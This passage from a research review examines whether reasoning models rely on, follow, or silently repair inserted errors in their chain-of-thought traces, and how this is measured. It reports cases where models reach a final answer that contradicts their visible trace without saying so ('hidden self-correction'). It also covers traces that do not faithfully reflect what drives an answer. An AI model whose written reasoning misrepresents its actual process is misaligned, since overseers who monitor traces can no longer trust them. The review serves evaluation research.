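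### Larger models, and answers the model already knows

The best-known finding of the 2023 study is that larger models often relied less on their reasoning. To save computation, Lanham and colleagues tested this by comparing models' answers with and without reasoning, which is the same as truncating the whole trace, rather than by inserting mistakes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six of them, it also changed its answer more often than any smaller model, probably because the smaller models could not yet use reasoning. In a separate test on addition, models changed their answers less often when they were larger and, at a given size, when the sums were easier. The researchers suggested using a less capable model where faithful reasoning matters.

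Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this comparison on the same eight tasks with the open model families Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and Pythia. Above a certain size, larger Llama 2 and Pythia models again changed their answers less often. The turning point came at about 1 billion parameters for Pythia and somewhere below 7 billion for Llama 2, rather than at 13 billion.

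The smallest models also seemed to ignore their reasoning, but for a different reason. A Pythia model with 70 million parameters gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 99.6% of AQuA questions and was right on only 25% of them. Small Pythia models tended to choose a favourite letter regardless of the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the rate of unchanged answers by the rate at which a model picks the same letter after the options have changed places:

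$$\frac{P(\text{same answer with and without reasoning})}{P(\text{same letter after shuffling the options})}$$

A higher ratio means the model relies less on its reasoning. A model that always picks the same letter has a ratio of 1, because both rates are 1. The largest Llama 2 model gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 92% of ARC Easy questions. If it still picks the right answer after the choices are shuffled, it will pick the same letter after only about a quarter of the shuffles, so its ratio will be between 3 and 4.

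This normalised measure correlates strongly with accuracy. Across models and tasks, the $R^2$ between the two (the share of variation that a straight line accounts for) was 0.74, compared with 0.025 before normalising. Part of this increase comes from the formula, because a more accurate model will more often change its letter when the right answer moves, which makes the denominator smaller. But when Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options between the two runs without dividing by anything, the $R^2$ was even higher, at 0.86.

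They object that a capable model may keep its answer because it already knows the answer. The largest Llama 2 model was right on 92.4% of ARC Easy questions without reasoning and on 91.8% with it. Its answers with and without reasoning therefore had to match on at least 84% of the questions, regardless of how it used the reasoning.

I think the objection is right about faithfulness but leaves the measurement of reliance mostly intact.

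A model that would give the same answer regardless of its trace relies little on that trace. The trace may still be faithful, since it could accurately set out the information the model has.

A model's reliance on its written reasoning can also differ between formats that are about equally accurate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a format in which the model splits the question into smaller ones and answers each in turn. Accuracy on four tasks was 86.0% and 85.6%, but an inserted mistake changed 9.6% of answers in the ordinary format and 28.7% in the split-question format.

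The two formats scored almost the same under truncation, 10.8 and 11.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. This is probably because truncation tests whether the model needs the text, while a wrong step tests whether it follows the text. For example, a model may be able to give the correct date a band was formed without written reasoning, but still use a false date that appears in its reasoning.

### When the model corrects itself

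The 2023 test works poorly on models that check their work in writing, because a model that corrects an inserted mistake keeps its original answer, just like a model that ignores the mistake.

This is a serious problem when testing current models. QwQ-32B recovered from nearly every wrong step on von Recum and colleagues' mathematics problems, so the 2023 test would show almost no reliance on its trace, even though the model wrote more after a wrong step than after a correct one.

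*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* changes the scoring to deal with this. The researchers tested six reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, inserting a step that restated the options wrongly, for instance by shifting every label by one letter. A model could pass by explicitly correcting the step and keeping its original conclusion, or by following the step and changing its conclusion to match. If it had originally chosen B and followed the shifted labels, it had to end on C.

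On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the pass rate ranged from 46% for a 7B distillation of DeepSeek-R1 to 58% for QwQ-32B. On easier factual questions it ranged from 49% to 68%. Larger models generally did better, the opposite of the 2023 trend, probably in part because repairs now count in a model's favour. The wording of the inserted step also mattered. With shifted labels on GPQA, QwQ-32B passed 40% of the time when the step read like ordinary reasoning and 69% when it read like a decision to go back and check. The new scoring solves only part of the problem, because a model that repairs the error without saying so still fails.

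The same researchers also replaced the conclusion at the end of the trace. On GPQA, QwQ-32B's final answer matched the new conclusion 20% of the time on average, compared with 41% for the 32B distillation. The rest of the trace still supported the original conclusion, so a low match rate may reflect reliance on the earlier steps rather than low reliance on the trace.

Jia and Mu inserted errors into the reasoning of three models and sorted the outcomes into silent bypass, spoken correction and error propagation, in which the model follows the error to a wrong answer. Among continuations without error propagation, the share classified as silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they instructed the language model that did the sorting. The share with error propagation is more reliable, because two human annotators agreed on whether the error had propagated in all 500 cases they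 checked. The table gives the error propagation share in percent.

| Model | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

For Gemma and Llama, which are not reasoning models, errors spread more often on harder tasks. Changing a number in the trace led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases in school arithmetic and 64.5% in a harder arithmetic task. This fits the view that a model relies on its trace when it can't easily get the answer without it. The figures for BBH are probably too high, because the scoring sometimes marked right answers as wrong. In a random sample, the annotators found error propagation in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. The BBH rate was still higher than the 15% they found for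 MMLU.

The low rates for the R1 distillation are harder to interpret. Jia and Mu attribute them to a habit of self-checking acquired in training. However, they edited the explanation the model writes after its reasoning trace, not the trace itself. If the finished trace was still in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from it. The model also solved only 38.5% of the school arithmetic problems, fewer than either of the other models, so the set-up may not have suited it.

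### A task that requires the written steps

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) avoids the problem of known answers by using a task that models can't do without writing out the steps. Four boxes hold the letters A to D. The model reads a list of between 2 and 24 swaps and writes down the full arrangement after each one. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a guess is right about 4% of the time. Without written steps, even the capable models did no better than guessing when there were four or more swaps.

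Xin then replaced one arrangement in the written steps with a false one. Suppose the boxes should hold B, A, C, D, but the edited step gives C, A, B, D. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, the correct result is B, A, D, C. A model that relies on the edited step will write C, A, D, B. Every later arrangement can be calculated in the same way, so no language model is needed to judge whether the tested model followed the error.

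Larger models followed the false step much more often. In the Qwen3 family, the rate rose from 16–18% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97–100% at 14 billion. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 showed the same pattern. No model returned to the correct sequence in more than 6% of cases.

Some of this increase is unavoidable, since a model that can't keep track of the boxes can't carry a false arrangement forward correctly either. Xin therefore also calculated the rate for just the problems where the model's own steps had been right up to the edit. On these problems, the rate for the instruction-trained Qwen3 models still rose from 44% at the smallest size to 99.6% at the largest.

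These results are compatible with the 2023 finding. Larger models can answer more questions without written steps, so they depend less on their traces for those questions. When they do need the steps, they follow them more consistently than small models do.

The low repair rate doesn't show what a reasoning model would do if it were free to compare the false arrangement with the previous line and redo the swap. Xin turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, and the prompt contained three worked examples in a fixed format that left no room for corrections.

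## Wrong steps as a test of error repair

Xin's prompt gave the models no chance to correct the false arrangement. When a model does have that chance, researchers can use the same edit to test whether it repairs errors. They insert a wrong step and count a correct final answer as a success. Anyone who plans to use the model can learn from the result whether one mistake will spoil a long piece of work.

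### Where an error can go

After the sign error in the two-digit puzzle, a model may carry the error forward and answer 61, or correct it explicitly and answer 64. Its trace may also reach 61 without any correction, while its answer is still 64. This can happen because a reasoning model writes an answer for the user after it closes the trace, and for a mathematics problem that answer often contains a short worked solution of its own.

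Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, told these outcomes apart by checking the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately. They tested Qwen3-4B and three distillations of DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MATH500, a harder set of mathematics problems. Given each question and its correct answer, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a reasoning trace that stopped immediately after an arithmetic error. The researchers put this opening at the start of the tested model's trace and let the model continue, so it had no earlier reasoning of its own to use.

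In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The inserted opening adds 3 and 4 to get 6. The 32B distillation continued from there, subtracted 6 from 16 and concluded that Janet makes $20 a day. It then closed the trace and wrote an answer that added 3 and 4 to get 7 and gave the correct total of $18.

On GSM8K, the three R1 distillations gave a right answer after a wrong trace in 55% to 77% of cases, and corrected the error inside the trace in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its trace more often on GSM8K (42.7% of cases) and gave a right answer after a wrong trace less often (20.1%). On MATH500, it corrected the error in its trace in 81.9% of cases. It gave a right answer after a wrong trace in 10.8% of MATH500 cases according to the paper's text, but 5.8% according to a table.

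Phan and colleagues call a right answer after a wrong trace *hidden self-correction*, and propose that the model detects the error internally without saying so. But in the duck problem, the answer shows the correct sum and only leaves out that the trace got it wrong. This still matters for supervision, because someone who read only the trace would have expected the model to answer $20.

The slips also lowered accuracy considerably. Qwen3-4B answered 96.0% of the GSM8K questions correctly without the edit and 62.8% with it. The 32B distillation fell from 94.5% to less than 80%.

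### Noticing the slip or solving the problem again

A model could reach $18 by correcting the false step 3 + 4 = 6. It could also ignore the trace and solve the problem again when it writes the answer, or reproduce the answer from its training data, since GSM8K is public. Phan and colleagues ran several variants of the test to separate these explanations. The table shows how often each model gave a right answer after a wrong trace on GSM8K, in percent.

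| Model | Basic test | "Wait" added after the slip | Trace closed at once | Question hidden | Answer made to cite the trace | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 3.0 | 80.5 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 48.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1 | 21.8 | 67.3 | 41.4 | 31.6 | 68.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 77.4 | 31.5 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 55.3 | 71.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.0 | 30.3 | 80.1 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 71.6 |

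The new problems test whether the models recovered by remembering the answers. GPT-5 rewrote each GSM8K question with different names, numbers and settings, so the question about ducks became one about an orchard with 30 oranges a day and had a different answer. The models recovered about as often as before or more often, so memory of the original answers can't explain the recoveries.

Closing the trace right after the slip prevents the model from correcting it in the trace, so this column measures only the accuracy of the answer. The models still solved between two-thirds and four-fifths of the problems, so for school arithmetic the working in the answer is usually enough. Qwen3-4B did better with its trace closed (80.5%) than when it could carry on thinking (62.8% in total), probably because a continued trace can end in a definite wrong conclusion, which the model may then copy into its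 answer.

The paper's claim that closing the trace gives the highest recovery rate holds only for GSM8K. On MATH500, closing the trace made almost no difference to the R1 distillations, and Qwen3-4B answered correctly in only 8.4% of cases with its trace closed, compared with about 90% when it could continue.

To test whether the models ignore the trace, the researchers hid the question and left only the corrupted trace. The R1 distillations still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases, so they must have been reading the trace. But in the paper's example, the trace repeats everything needed to solve the problem: 16 eggs, 3 eaten, 4 used for baking and a price of $2. A model can take those numbers from the trace and solve the problem afresh, ignoring the trace's reasoning.

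Making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" has a similar weakness. The recovery rate fell for every model, which suggests that the phrase pushed them towards the trace's conclusion. The larger distillations still recovered more than half the time, but they could have solved the problem again after writing the phrase.

The table's figures are low when "Wait" is added after the slip because, according to Phan and colleagues, the models then more often fixed the error in the trace itself. They didn't always fix it. In the duck problem, the 32B distillation wrote that something seemed wrong and double-checked its work, but started the check from "uses 6" and confirmed $20.

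These results fit a simple explanation, that the model works the problem out again in its answer from whatever numbers it can find. Phan and colleagues also offer evidence from inside the models for a more specific explanation. They averaged each model's activations over the words of its answer, separately for runs that had recovered from a slip and for ordinary runs with a correct trace. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space, which they call the critique vector. When they translated it into vocabulary, words such as "Nope", "wrongly" and "Wait" ranked near the top.

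Adding this vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy after a slip from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The 77% comes from a separate experiment with random sampling, whereas the feature analysis used the most probable token at each point. The vector clearly influences recovery, but this doesn't show that it detects errors, because a vector that made the model more likely to recalculate instead of copying the trace's conclusion would have much the same effect.

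A further check in the paper doesn't settle the matter. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish recovered runs from ordinary ones, then applied it to runs with a slip from which the model had failed to recover. It labelled about two-thirds of these failures as recoveries. Phan and colleagues treat this as close to the 50% expected by chance, but a classifier that detected recovery should have labelled hardly any failures that way. It had probably learnt in part to detect corrupted traces. A second classifier, trained only on runs with slips, did separate recoveries from failures well. But the answers in the two groups differ, so it may have learnt to distinguish recalculating from copying.

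The paper's baselines are also hard to reconcile. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on ordinary GSM8K is 96.0% in one table and 57.7% in the table showing the vector's effect on unedited problems.

The models rarely recovered from their own errors. When an unedited GSM8K trace reached a wrong conclusion, the answer was right 5% to 11% of the time. After an inserted slip, the equivalent figure for the R1 distillations was at least 55%. A difference in difficulty between the two kinds of error seems a more likely explanation than the one Phan and colleagues infer, that models use their critical ability only when someone inserts an error. A model that goes wrong unaided has usually met something it can't do, and will probably get it wrong again in the answer. Few models would write 3 + 4 = 6 unprompted, and nearly all can correct it. Tests with inserted slips therefore probably overstate how well models repair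 their own mistakes.

### One false sum in a supplied solution

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tests a similar edit on 13 models, including several proprietary ones. Each model received a GSM8K question and the first steps of the dataset's solution, and was asked to finish it. In one version the steps were correct. In the other, a simple program had changed the result of one equation, for example from 9 × 4 = 36 to 9 × 4 = 15. Comparing the two versions isolates the harm done by the false result more cleanly than the seven-edit benchmark did. The table gives accuracy in percent.

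| Model | Correct steps | One false sum | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 | −58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 | −56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 | −35 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 | −29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 | −25 |
| Mistral Large | 97 | 89 | −8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 | −7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 98 | 92 | −6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 94 | −5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 95 | −4 |
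| Qwen3 235B | 99 | 96 | −3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 | +1 |

The two smallest models lost more than half of their accuracy, and the two 8-billion-parameter models lost about a third. The four models with published sizes above 100 billion parameters lost between 3 and 8 points, in no clear order of size. Most of the benefit of size therefore appears somewhere between 8 billion and 109 billion parameters, a range in which the study has no model of known size.

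The text of the paper gives GPT-4o-mini's drop as 7%, but the table shows 25 points. In the table, GPT-5.2 drops by 7 points, so the text may name the wrong OpenAI model. The paper marks only the drops of Gemma and Ministral 3B in this table as statistically significant. It is puzzling that Llama's 35-point drop is unmarked, since the paper marks a 7-point drop as significant in another test.

Aravindan and Kejriwal describe three ways models handled an inserted arithmetic error. In a problem about buttons, the inserted text gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of the correct 28. In a problem about money, the inserted text gave $40 − $7 as $89. Gemini 3 Flash recalculated the amount and noted that the supplied solution had a typo. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, then recalculated everything without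 naming the error.

These examples vary in difficulty. An answer of $89 is clearly impossible, since subtracting money from $40 cannot leave more than $40, whereas 54 is only slightly off. The program that made the errors did not control how obvious they were, so part of the recovery may come from the obvious cases.

A second edit in the study left the correct equation in place and added a sentence saying that the author of the problem thinks the result is something else. Average accuracy fell by only 3 points, compared with 18 when the false result replaced the true one. Gemma 3 4B lost 7 points instead of 56. The false sum evidently does so much damage because small models struggle when they have to work out the correct number again. They can cope with a false statement as long as that number is still available.

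Gemini's remark about a typo in "the partial solution" suggests that it treated the text as someone else's work, which may well make a model more likely to point out errors. The study is therefore better evidence of how models continue solutions they are given than of how they repair errors in their own traces.

### Repeated errors, and finding where the error is

A single wrong step hardly affected most of the models in the seven-edit benchmark. Von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps in the same trace, letting the model write one paragraph between insertions. In this test, they used only the logic problems and placed the first wrong step 30% of the way through the trace.

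They also gave the models BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark in which the model reads a worked solution and has to identify the first wrong step. Its five tasks are closing brackets in the right order, logical deduction, arithmetic, keeping track of shuffled objects, and sorting words. The table compares the results of the two tests, in percent.

| Model | Right answer after 1 wrong step | Right answer after 5 wrong steps | Finds error: brackets | Finds error: deduction | Finds error: arithmetic | Finds error: shuffled objects | Finds error: sorting |
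|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 45.6 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 55.3 | 51.6 | 11.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 84.9 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 88.2 | 72.8 | 16.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0 | 88.1 | 10.3 | 14.0 | 70.8 | 54.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 96.8 | 91.4 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 26.8 | 67.7 | 1.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 39.7 | 30.1 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 25.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.9 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 59.2 |
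| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9 | 94.7 | 42.4 | 31.4 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 30.7 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 | 52.3 | 54.3 | 89.5 | 94.5 | 54.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 53.2 |

After five wrong steps, QwQ-32B still gave the right answer 99.1% of the time, while the 1.5B model's accuracy fell to 45.6%. Most of that drop came with the second wrong step, which lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 52.0%.

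The success rates understate the effect on the larger models. When the number of wrong steps rose from one to five, failures became two to five times as common in seven of the nine models. The 32B distillation's failure rate, for example, rose from 1.1% to 5.3%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus improved. This is hard to explain by the wrong steps themselves and suggests that the repeated interruptions also have an effect. Inserting five correct steps in the same places would have shown how large that effect is.

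The right-hand side of the table shows that a model can recover from an error without being good at finding one. Nemotron identified the faulty step in only 5.2% of the deduction problems and 1.4% of the sorting problems, but reached the right answer 96.8% of the time after a wrong step. Three of the five task types also appear among the logic problems in the recovery test, so different subjects don't fully explain the gap. The choice of problems explains part of the gap, because the recovery test used only problems that every model had already solved. The solutions in BIG-Bench Mistake also come from elsewhere, and a model has to name the exact step to get credit.

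Another explanation is that solving a problem again is often easier than checking someone's working. Phan and colleagues noticed that strong reasoning models given BIG-Bench Mistake tended to solve the problem instead of looking for the error, so they added an instruction to stop this. Recovery tests don't penalise a model for solving the problem again.

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are better than ordinary ones at locating errors. This is true of the strongest, such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 82.7% in deduction, but not of all of them. GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, scored 40.7% in deduction and 35.0% in sorting, ahead of the 32B distillation on both, although GPT-4's prompt included worked examples.

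### Recognising a bad line of thought without leaving it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found almost the reverse. Their models could tell that a piece of reasoning was unhelpful but often failed to recover from it. They mainly tested five R1 distillations, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, science and programming.

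They prepared four kinds of unhelpful thought. An uninformative thought consists of filler phrases with no content. An irrelevant thought is a solution to an unrelated question. A misdirecting thought is a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, such as finding $p(6)$ for a polynomial of degree 3 when the original question asks for $p(8)$ for a polynomial of degree 5. An incorrect thought is an attempt at the original question that ends in a wrong answer. They obtained the incorrect thoughts by sampling the 1.5B distillation five times on each question and keeping a trace that ended in a wrong answer.

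In the first test, each model received a question and a thought and had to say whether the thought was useful. The models identified most uninformative, irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts, and larger models did better. The models were poor at identifying incorrect thoughts, and much worse at it than at solving the same questions from scratch. Every thought in the test was unhelpful, so a bias towards answering no would raise a model's score, but the low scores on incorrect thoughts show that the models did not always answer no.

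Then the researchers inserted the same thoughts at the start of each model's reasoning trace and let the model continue reasoning. Without an inserted thought, every model's accuracy was above 70%. All four kinds of thought lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. Irrelevant thoughts caused some of the largest drops, though the models had easily recognised them when asked.

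Smaller models recovered better than larger ones from short irrelevant thoughts. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first 10% of an irrelevant thought, the smallest distilled model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The s1.1 and EXAONE Deep families showed the same tendency. With longer irrelevant thoughts, the smaller models lost most of this advantage.

The researchers read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70B model after short irrelevant thoughts. In 16 of the successes, the model identified in its trace that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only when it wrote its answer, much as the R1 distillations did with the ducks. The other five were lucky guesses. In 28 of the failures, the model kept working on the wrong question. It checked its work at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but only by checking a calculation within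 the wrong problem, never the choice of problem.

The failed traces qualify the idea that doubt drives recovery, because they contained plenty of self-checking that was too local to help. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect thoughts and complete misdirecting thoughts, but even then the models regained at most about half of their normal accuracy. For the other kinds of thought, the gain was between 2 and 13 points. Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes in their reasoning changed almost nothing.

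### Why the results disagree

QwQ-32B recovered from five wrong steps, while the models in Yang and colleagues' study often failed to recover from one bad thought. The choice of models explains little of this difference, because both studies include distillations of the same sizes, from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The content and position of the inserted text explain much more.

The most obvious difference is length. A wrong step in the seven-edit benchmark is typically a sentence or two, while an incorrect thought in Yang and colleagues' study is a whole trace, with its working and a boxed final answer. The paper's example also includes a statement that the calculation can be trusted. The model only has to close the trace and repeat the answer. The study's results with misdirecting thoughts support this explanation, since the complete versions did far more damage than the first 10% alone.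 Yang and colleagues did not shorten the incorrect thoughts, because cutting them might have removed the error, so the study does not directly test the effect of length when the reasoning contains a mistake.

The length of the inserted text can't fully explain the difference, because Phan and colleagues also inserted only a few sentences. After a wrong step one-tenth of the way through a trace, the 14B and 32B distillations solved 99% and 98% of von Recum and colleagues' competition problems. When Phan and colleagues put an error at the start, the same two models solved fewer than 84% and 80% of GSM8K problems, which are generally much easier. Differences in sampling method and in how clear the errors were may explain part of this gap. But the models in von Recum and colleagues' benchmark could also build on the beginning of their own successful trace, while those Phan and colleagues tested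 had no earlier reasoning to use.

The effect of an edit's position is hard to separate from the effect of the model's own reasoning, because the earlier the edit, the less of its own work the model keeps. When von Recum and colleagues inserted the opening of an unrelated trace into reasoning on mathematics problems, EXAONE-Deep-32B had a low success rate of 49% with the cut at 0.1, which rose to 71% at 0.5 and 80% at 0.9. Its weakness matches what Yang and colleagues found in the EXAONE Deep family. QwQ-32B's success rate instead fell from 97% to 88%, so keeping more of their own reasoning doesn't help all models. An experimenter could separate the two factors by inserting the same error at the same depth, once after the model's own reasoning and once after equally correct reasoning by another author.

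Von Recum and colleagues consider Yang and colleagues' set-up less realistic and closer to an attack on the prompt, because it uses none of the tested model's own trace. This is a fair criticism of inserting whole thoughts with no earlier reasoning leading to them. However, the inserted text is quite close to what the tested models write. Most of it came from R1 distillations, whereas an ordinary Qwen model wrote the wrong steps in the benchmark. Yang and colleagues' thoughts may have been harder to reject partly because they read like the tested models' own writing.

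The two studies also selected their questions differently. The 1.5B distillation had solved every problem in the benchmark, whereas Yang and colleagues could test incorrect thoughts only on questions that model had got wrong at least once in five attempts. Their questions are therefore likely to be harder, and a model is less able to start over on a question it finds hard. Yang and colleagues compared each model with its own accuracy on the same questions, so this difference can't explain the drop itself, but it may have made the drop larger.

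In practice, the benchmark covers isolated slips in otherwise sound reasoning, on problems the model can solve. A model that does well on it may still do poorly when it has committed to the wrong approach from the start, which is the situation Yang and colleagues describe.

### Whether the inserted steps are wrong

All of these recovery rates depend on the inserted step being wrong, and the studies vary a lot in how well they ensure that. The seven-edit benchmark does so least well, and its printed example of a wrong step is true. The model that wrote its wrong steps was given the problem and the reasoning so far, but no correct solution to depart from. Lanham and colleagues at least estimated that 80% or more of their edits were plausible mistakes.

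The repeated insertions make this less worrying than it would be for a single step. Suppose that each inserted step is really false with probability $v$, independently of the others. The share of traces that contain at least one false step after five insertions is then

$$1 - (1 - v)^5$$

If only one step in five were false, 67% of traces with five insertions would contain at least one false step. QwQ-32B failed in 0.9% of its runs with five insertions. Even if every failure happened in a trace with a false step, its failure rate on those traces would be 0.9% / 0.67, or about 1.3%. So its ability to recover on these problems is fairly well established, whatever the quality of the individual steps. We can't use the same reasoning to estimate how much one real error harms a weaker model, because the interruptions may also do harm.

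Phan and colleagues had a better safeguard. They gave GPT-5 the correct answer and asked for a calculation error, such as 3 × 12 = 38, which anyone can check. Aravindan and Kejriwal's program is safer still, because it starts from a true equation and changes the result. Yang and colleagues know that each incorrect thought ends in a wrong answer, but not where it goes wrong. Much of the thought may be sound, and a model would be right to keep that part and replace the rest.

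An edit can also lower the score without introducing anything false. In another of their tests, Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the units partway through a solution. One problem asks how many minutes it takes to wash 64 windows, and the edited solution gives the time as 9,600 seconds, which equals 160 minutes, so the step is true. GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600 and was marked wrong. Across the 13 models, changing the units lowered accuracy by about 9 points. The researchers advise caution about this result because many of the questions don't specify a unit for the answer.

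The false steps that are easiest to guarantee are often the easiest to spot. The program that turned 40 − 7 into 89 also produced, in the test with the problem's author, the claim that three-quarters of 4,000 is −8,528. A model can reject a number like that without following the argument. Asking a language model for a plausible mistake gives subtler errors, but it is less certain that they are errors. Experimenters could make errors that are both subtle and certain by changing a result to one that a common slip, such as a forgotten carry or a reversed sign, would produce. If they also calculated the wrong answer that follows from it, they could distinguish a model that used the false step from one that went wrong for some other reason.

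## Fabricated facts and lemmas

A model can catch a wrong step such as 3 + 4 = 6 by redoing one line. A fabricated lemma, such as a false theorem introduced with "I remember that", is harder to check because it covers many cases and comes with no working to redo. The model has to try the claim on some cases, look for a proof or compare it with the question.

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), which tests whether models can refute incorrect solutions, gives a useful definition. A claim has a set of conditions $\mathcal H$ and a proposition $\mathcal P$, and it is true if every input that meets the conditions also satisfies the proposition:

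$$\mathcal H(x) \Longrightarrow \mathcal P(x)$$

A counterexample to a lemma is an input that meets the lemma's conditions but makes its conclusion false. One counterexample refutes the lemma, but a few successful cases don't prove it. A model that checks three small numbers and finds that the lemma holds for all of them may therefore accept a false lemma for sensible reasons.

### How the benchmark makes them

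For the seven-edit benchmark, von Recum and colleagues told Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct that it was "an evil mathematician" and gave it the problem and the reasoning so far. It had to invent one theorem, lemma, corollary or definition that looked helpful but was completely false. They told it to write in the first person and start with a phrase such as "I know that" or "I remember that", so the statement reads like something the tested model has recalled.

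If the previous step was only a mathematical manipulation, the prompt allowed the writer to continue it wrongly instead of inventing a fact. Some of the "fabricated facts" are therefore probably ordinary wrong steps, and the paper doesn't report how many. This may be one reason the two edits have such similar effects. With the cut at 0.1, the average success rates after a false fact and a wrong step are even closer in science (87.8% and 87.6%) and logic (91.8% and 91.9%) than in mathematics.

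The prompt also calls for a mathematical statement, and the paper has no separate version of the prompt for other subjects. Some of the logic problems are about what caused an event or whether an argument is a fallacy. It's unclear what a helpful-looking theorem would be for those problems, and the paper gives no example.

### The printed example

The example that the paper does print comes from the puzzle about placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number N. The inserted text claims that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. As an equation, that is

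$$9N = (500 + N) - 10$$

which gives 8N = 490 and N = 61.25. No whole number satisfies the equation, so every two-digit number is a counterexample. For 23, for instance, nine times the number is 207, while the lemma predicts 513.

The lemma also contradicts the question. In the puzzle, the three-digit number is 12 less than nine times N, so 9N = (500 + N) + 12. Combining this equation with the lemma gives −10 = 12, and using the lemma instead gives N = 61.25, which is obviously not a two-digit number.

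The 14B distillation of DeepSeek-R1 rejected the lemma at once. It wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", restated the condition from the question and began to turn it into an equation. It never tested the lemma on a number, although it had tested 23 when the inserted step was correct. It seems to have treated the lemma as a misquotation of the question.

That dealt with this lemma efficiently, but it didn't require the model to judge whether the general claim was true. The example therefore tests whether the model keeps track of the question. The paper doesn't report how often models rejected false facts this way and how often they tested them.

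### What a harder lemma would need

A false lemma has to meet three conditions to be a real test of whether a model checks general claims.

A fabricated lemma must be consistent with the question, or the model can reject it by rereading the question. It must also hold in the easy cases a model is likely to try first. The most convincing false lemmas are nearly true, but the benchmark's prompt asks for something completely false. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that grade reasoning step by step, includes a suitable type of error called domain inconsistency, a statement that is valid in other areas or cases but not in the current problem.

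Finally, the lemma should change the model's answer only if the model applies it, and the new answer should preferably be one particular wrong answer. Otherwise the experimenter can't tell whether the model used the lemma or was merely distracted by it.

The earlier lemma for this puzzle, the distorted shortcut for multiplying by nine, works somewhat better because it doesn't restate any condition in the question and it leads to a plausible wrong answer. But almost any test case shows that the lemma is false, and the model can also reject the answer, 58, by substituting it back into the question.

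A classic counting problem meets all three conditions. Mark $n$ points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and suppose that no three lines cross at the same point inside. How many regions do the lines make? For one to five points, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A false lemma could be "I remember that each extra point doubles the number of regions." The true formula is

$$1 + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{4}$$

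For six points this gives 1 + 15 + 15 = 31, while the lemma gives 32. Nothing in the question contradicts the lemma, and all the smaller cases support it. To test the lemma on six points, the model has to solve the problem itself. An answer of 32 would be good evidence that the model had used the lemma.

This problem is famous, so a model may well have memorized the trap. An experimenter would need less familiar problems with the same structure. Inserting the true formula in a separate run, also introduced with "I remember that", would help measure how much a recalled lemma changes the reasoning when the lemma is correct.

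### Results by subject and position

The table gives the success rates, in percent, of single continuations after a fabricated fact. For comparison, the last row gives the average success rate after a correct added step.

| Model | Maths, 0.1 | Maths, 0.5 | Maths, 0.9 | Science, 0.1 | Science, 0.5 | Science, 0.9 | Logic, 0.1 | Logic, 0.5 | Logic, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.9 | 88.5 | 93.7 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 85.7 | 59.6 | 65.5 | 79.9 |
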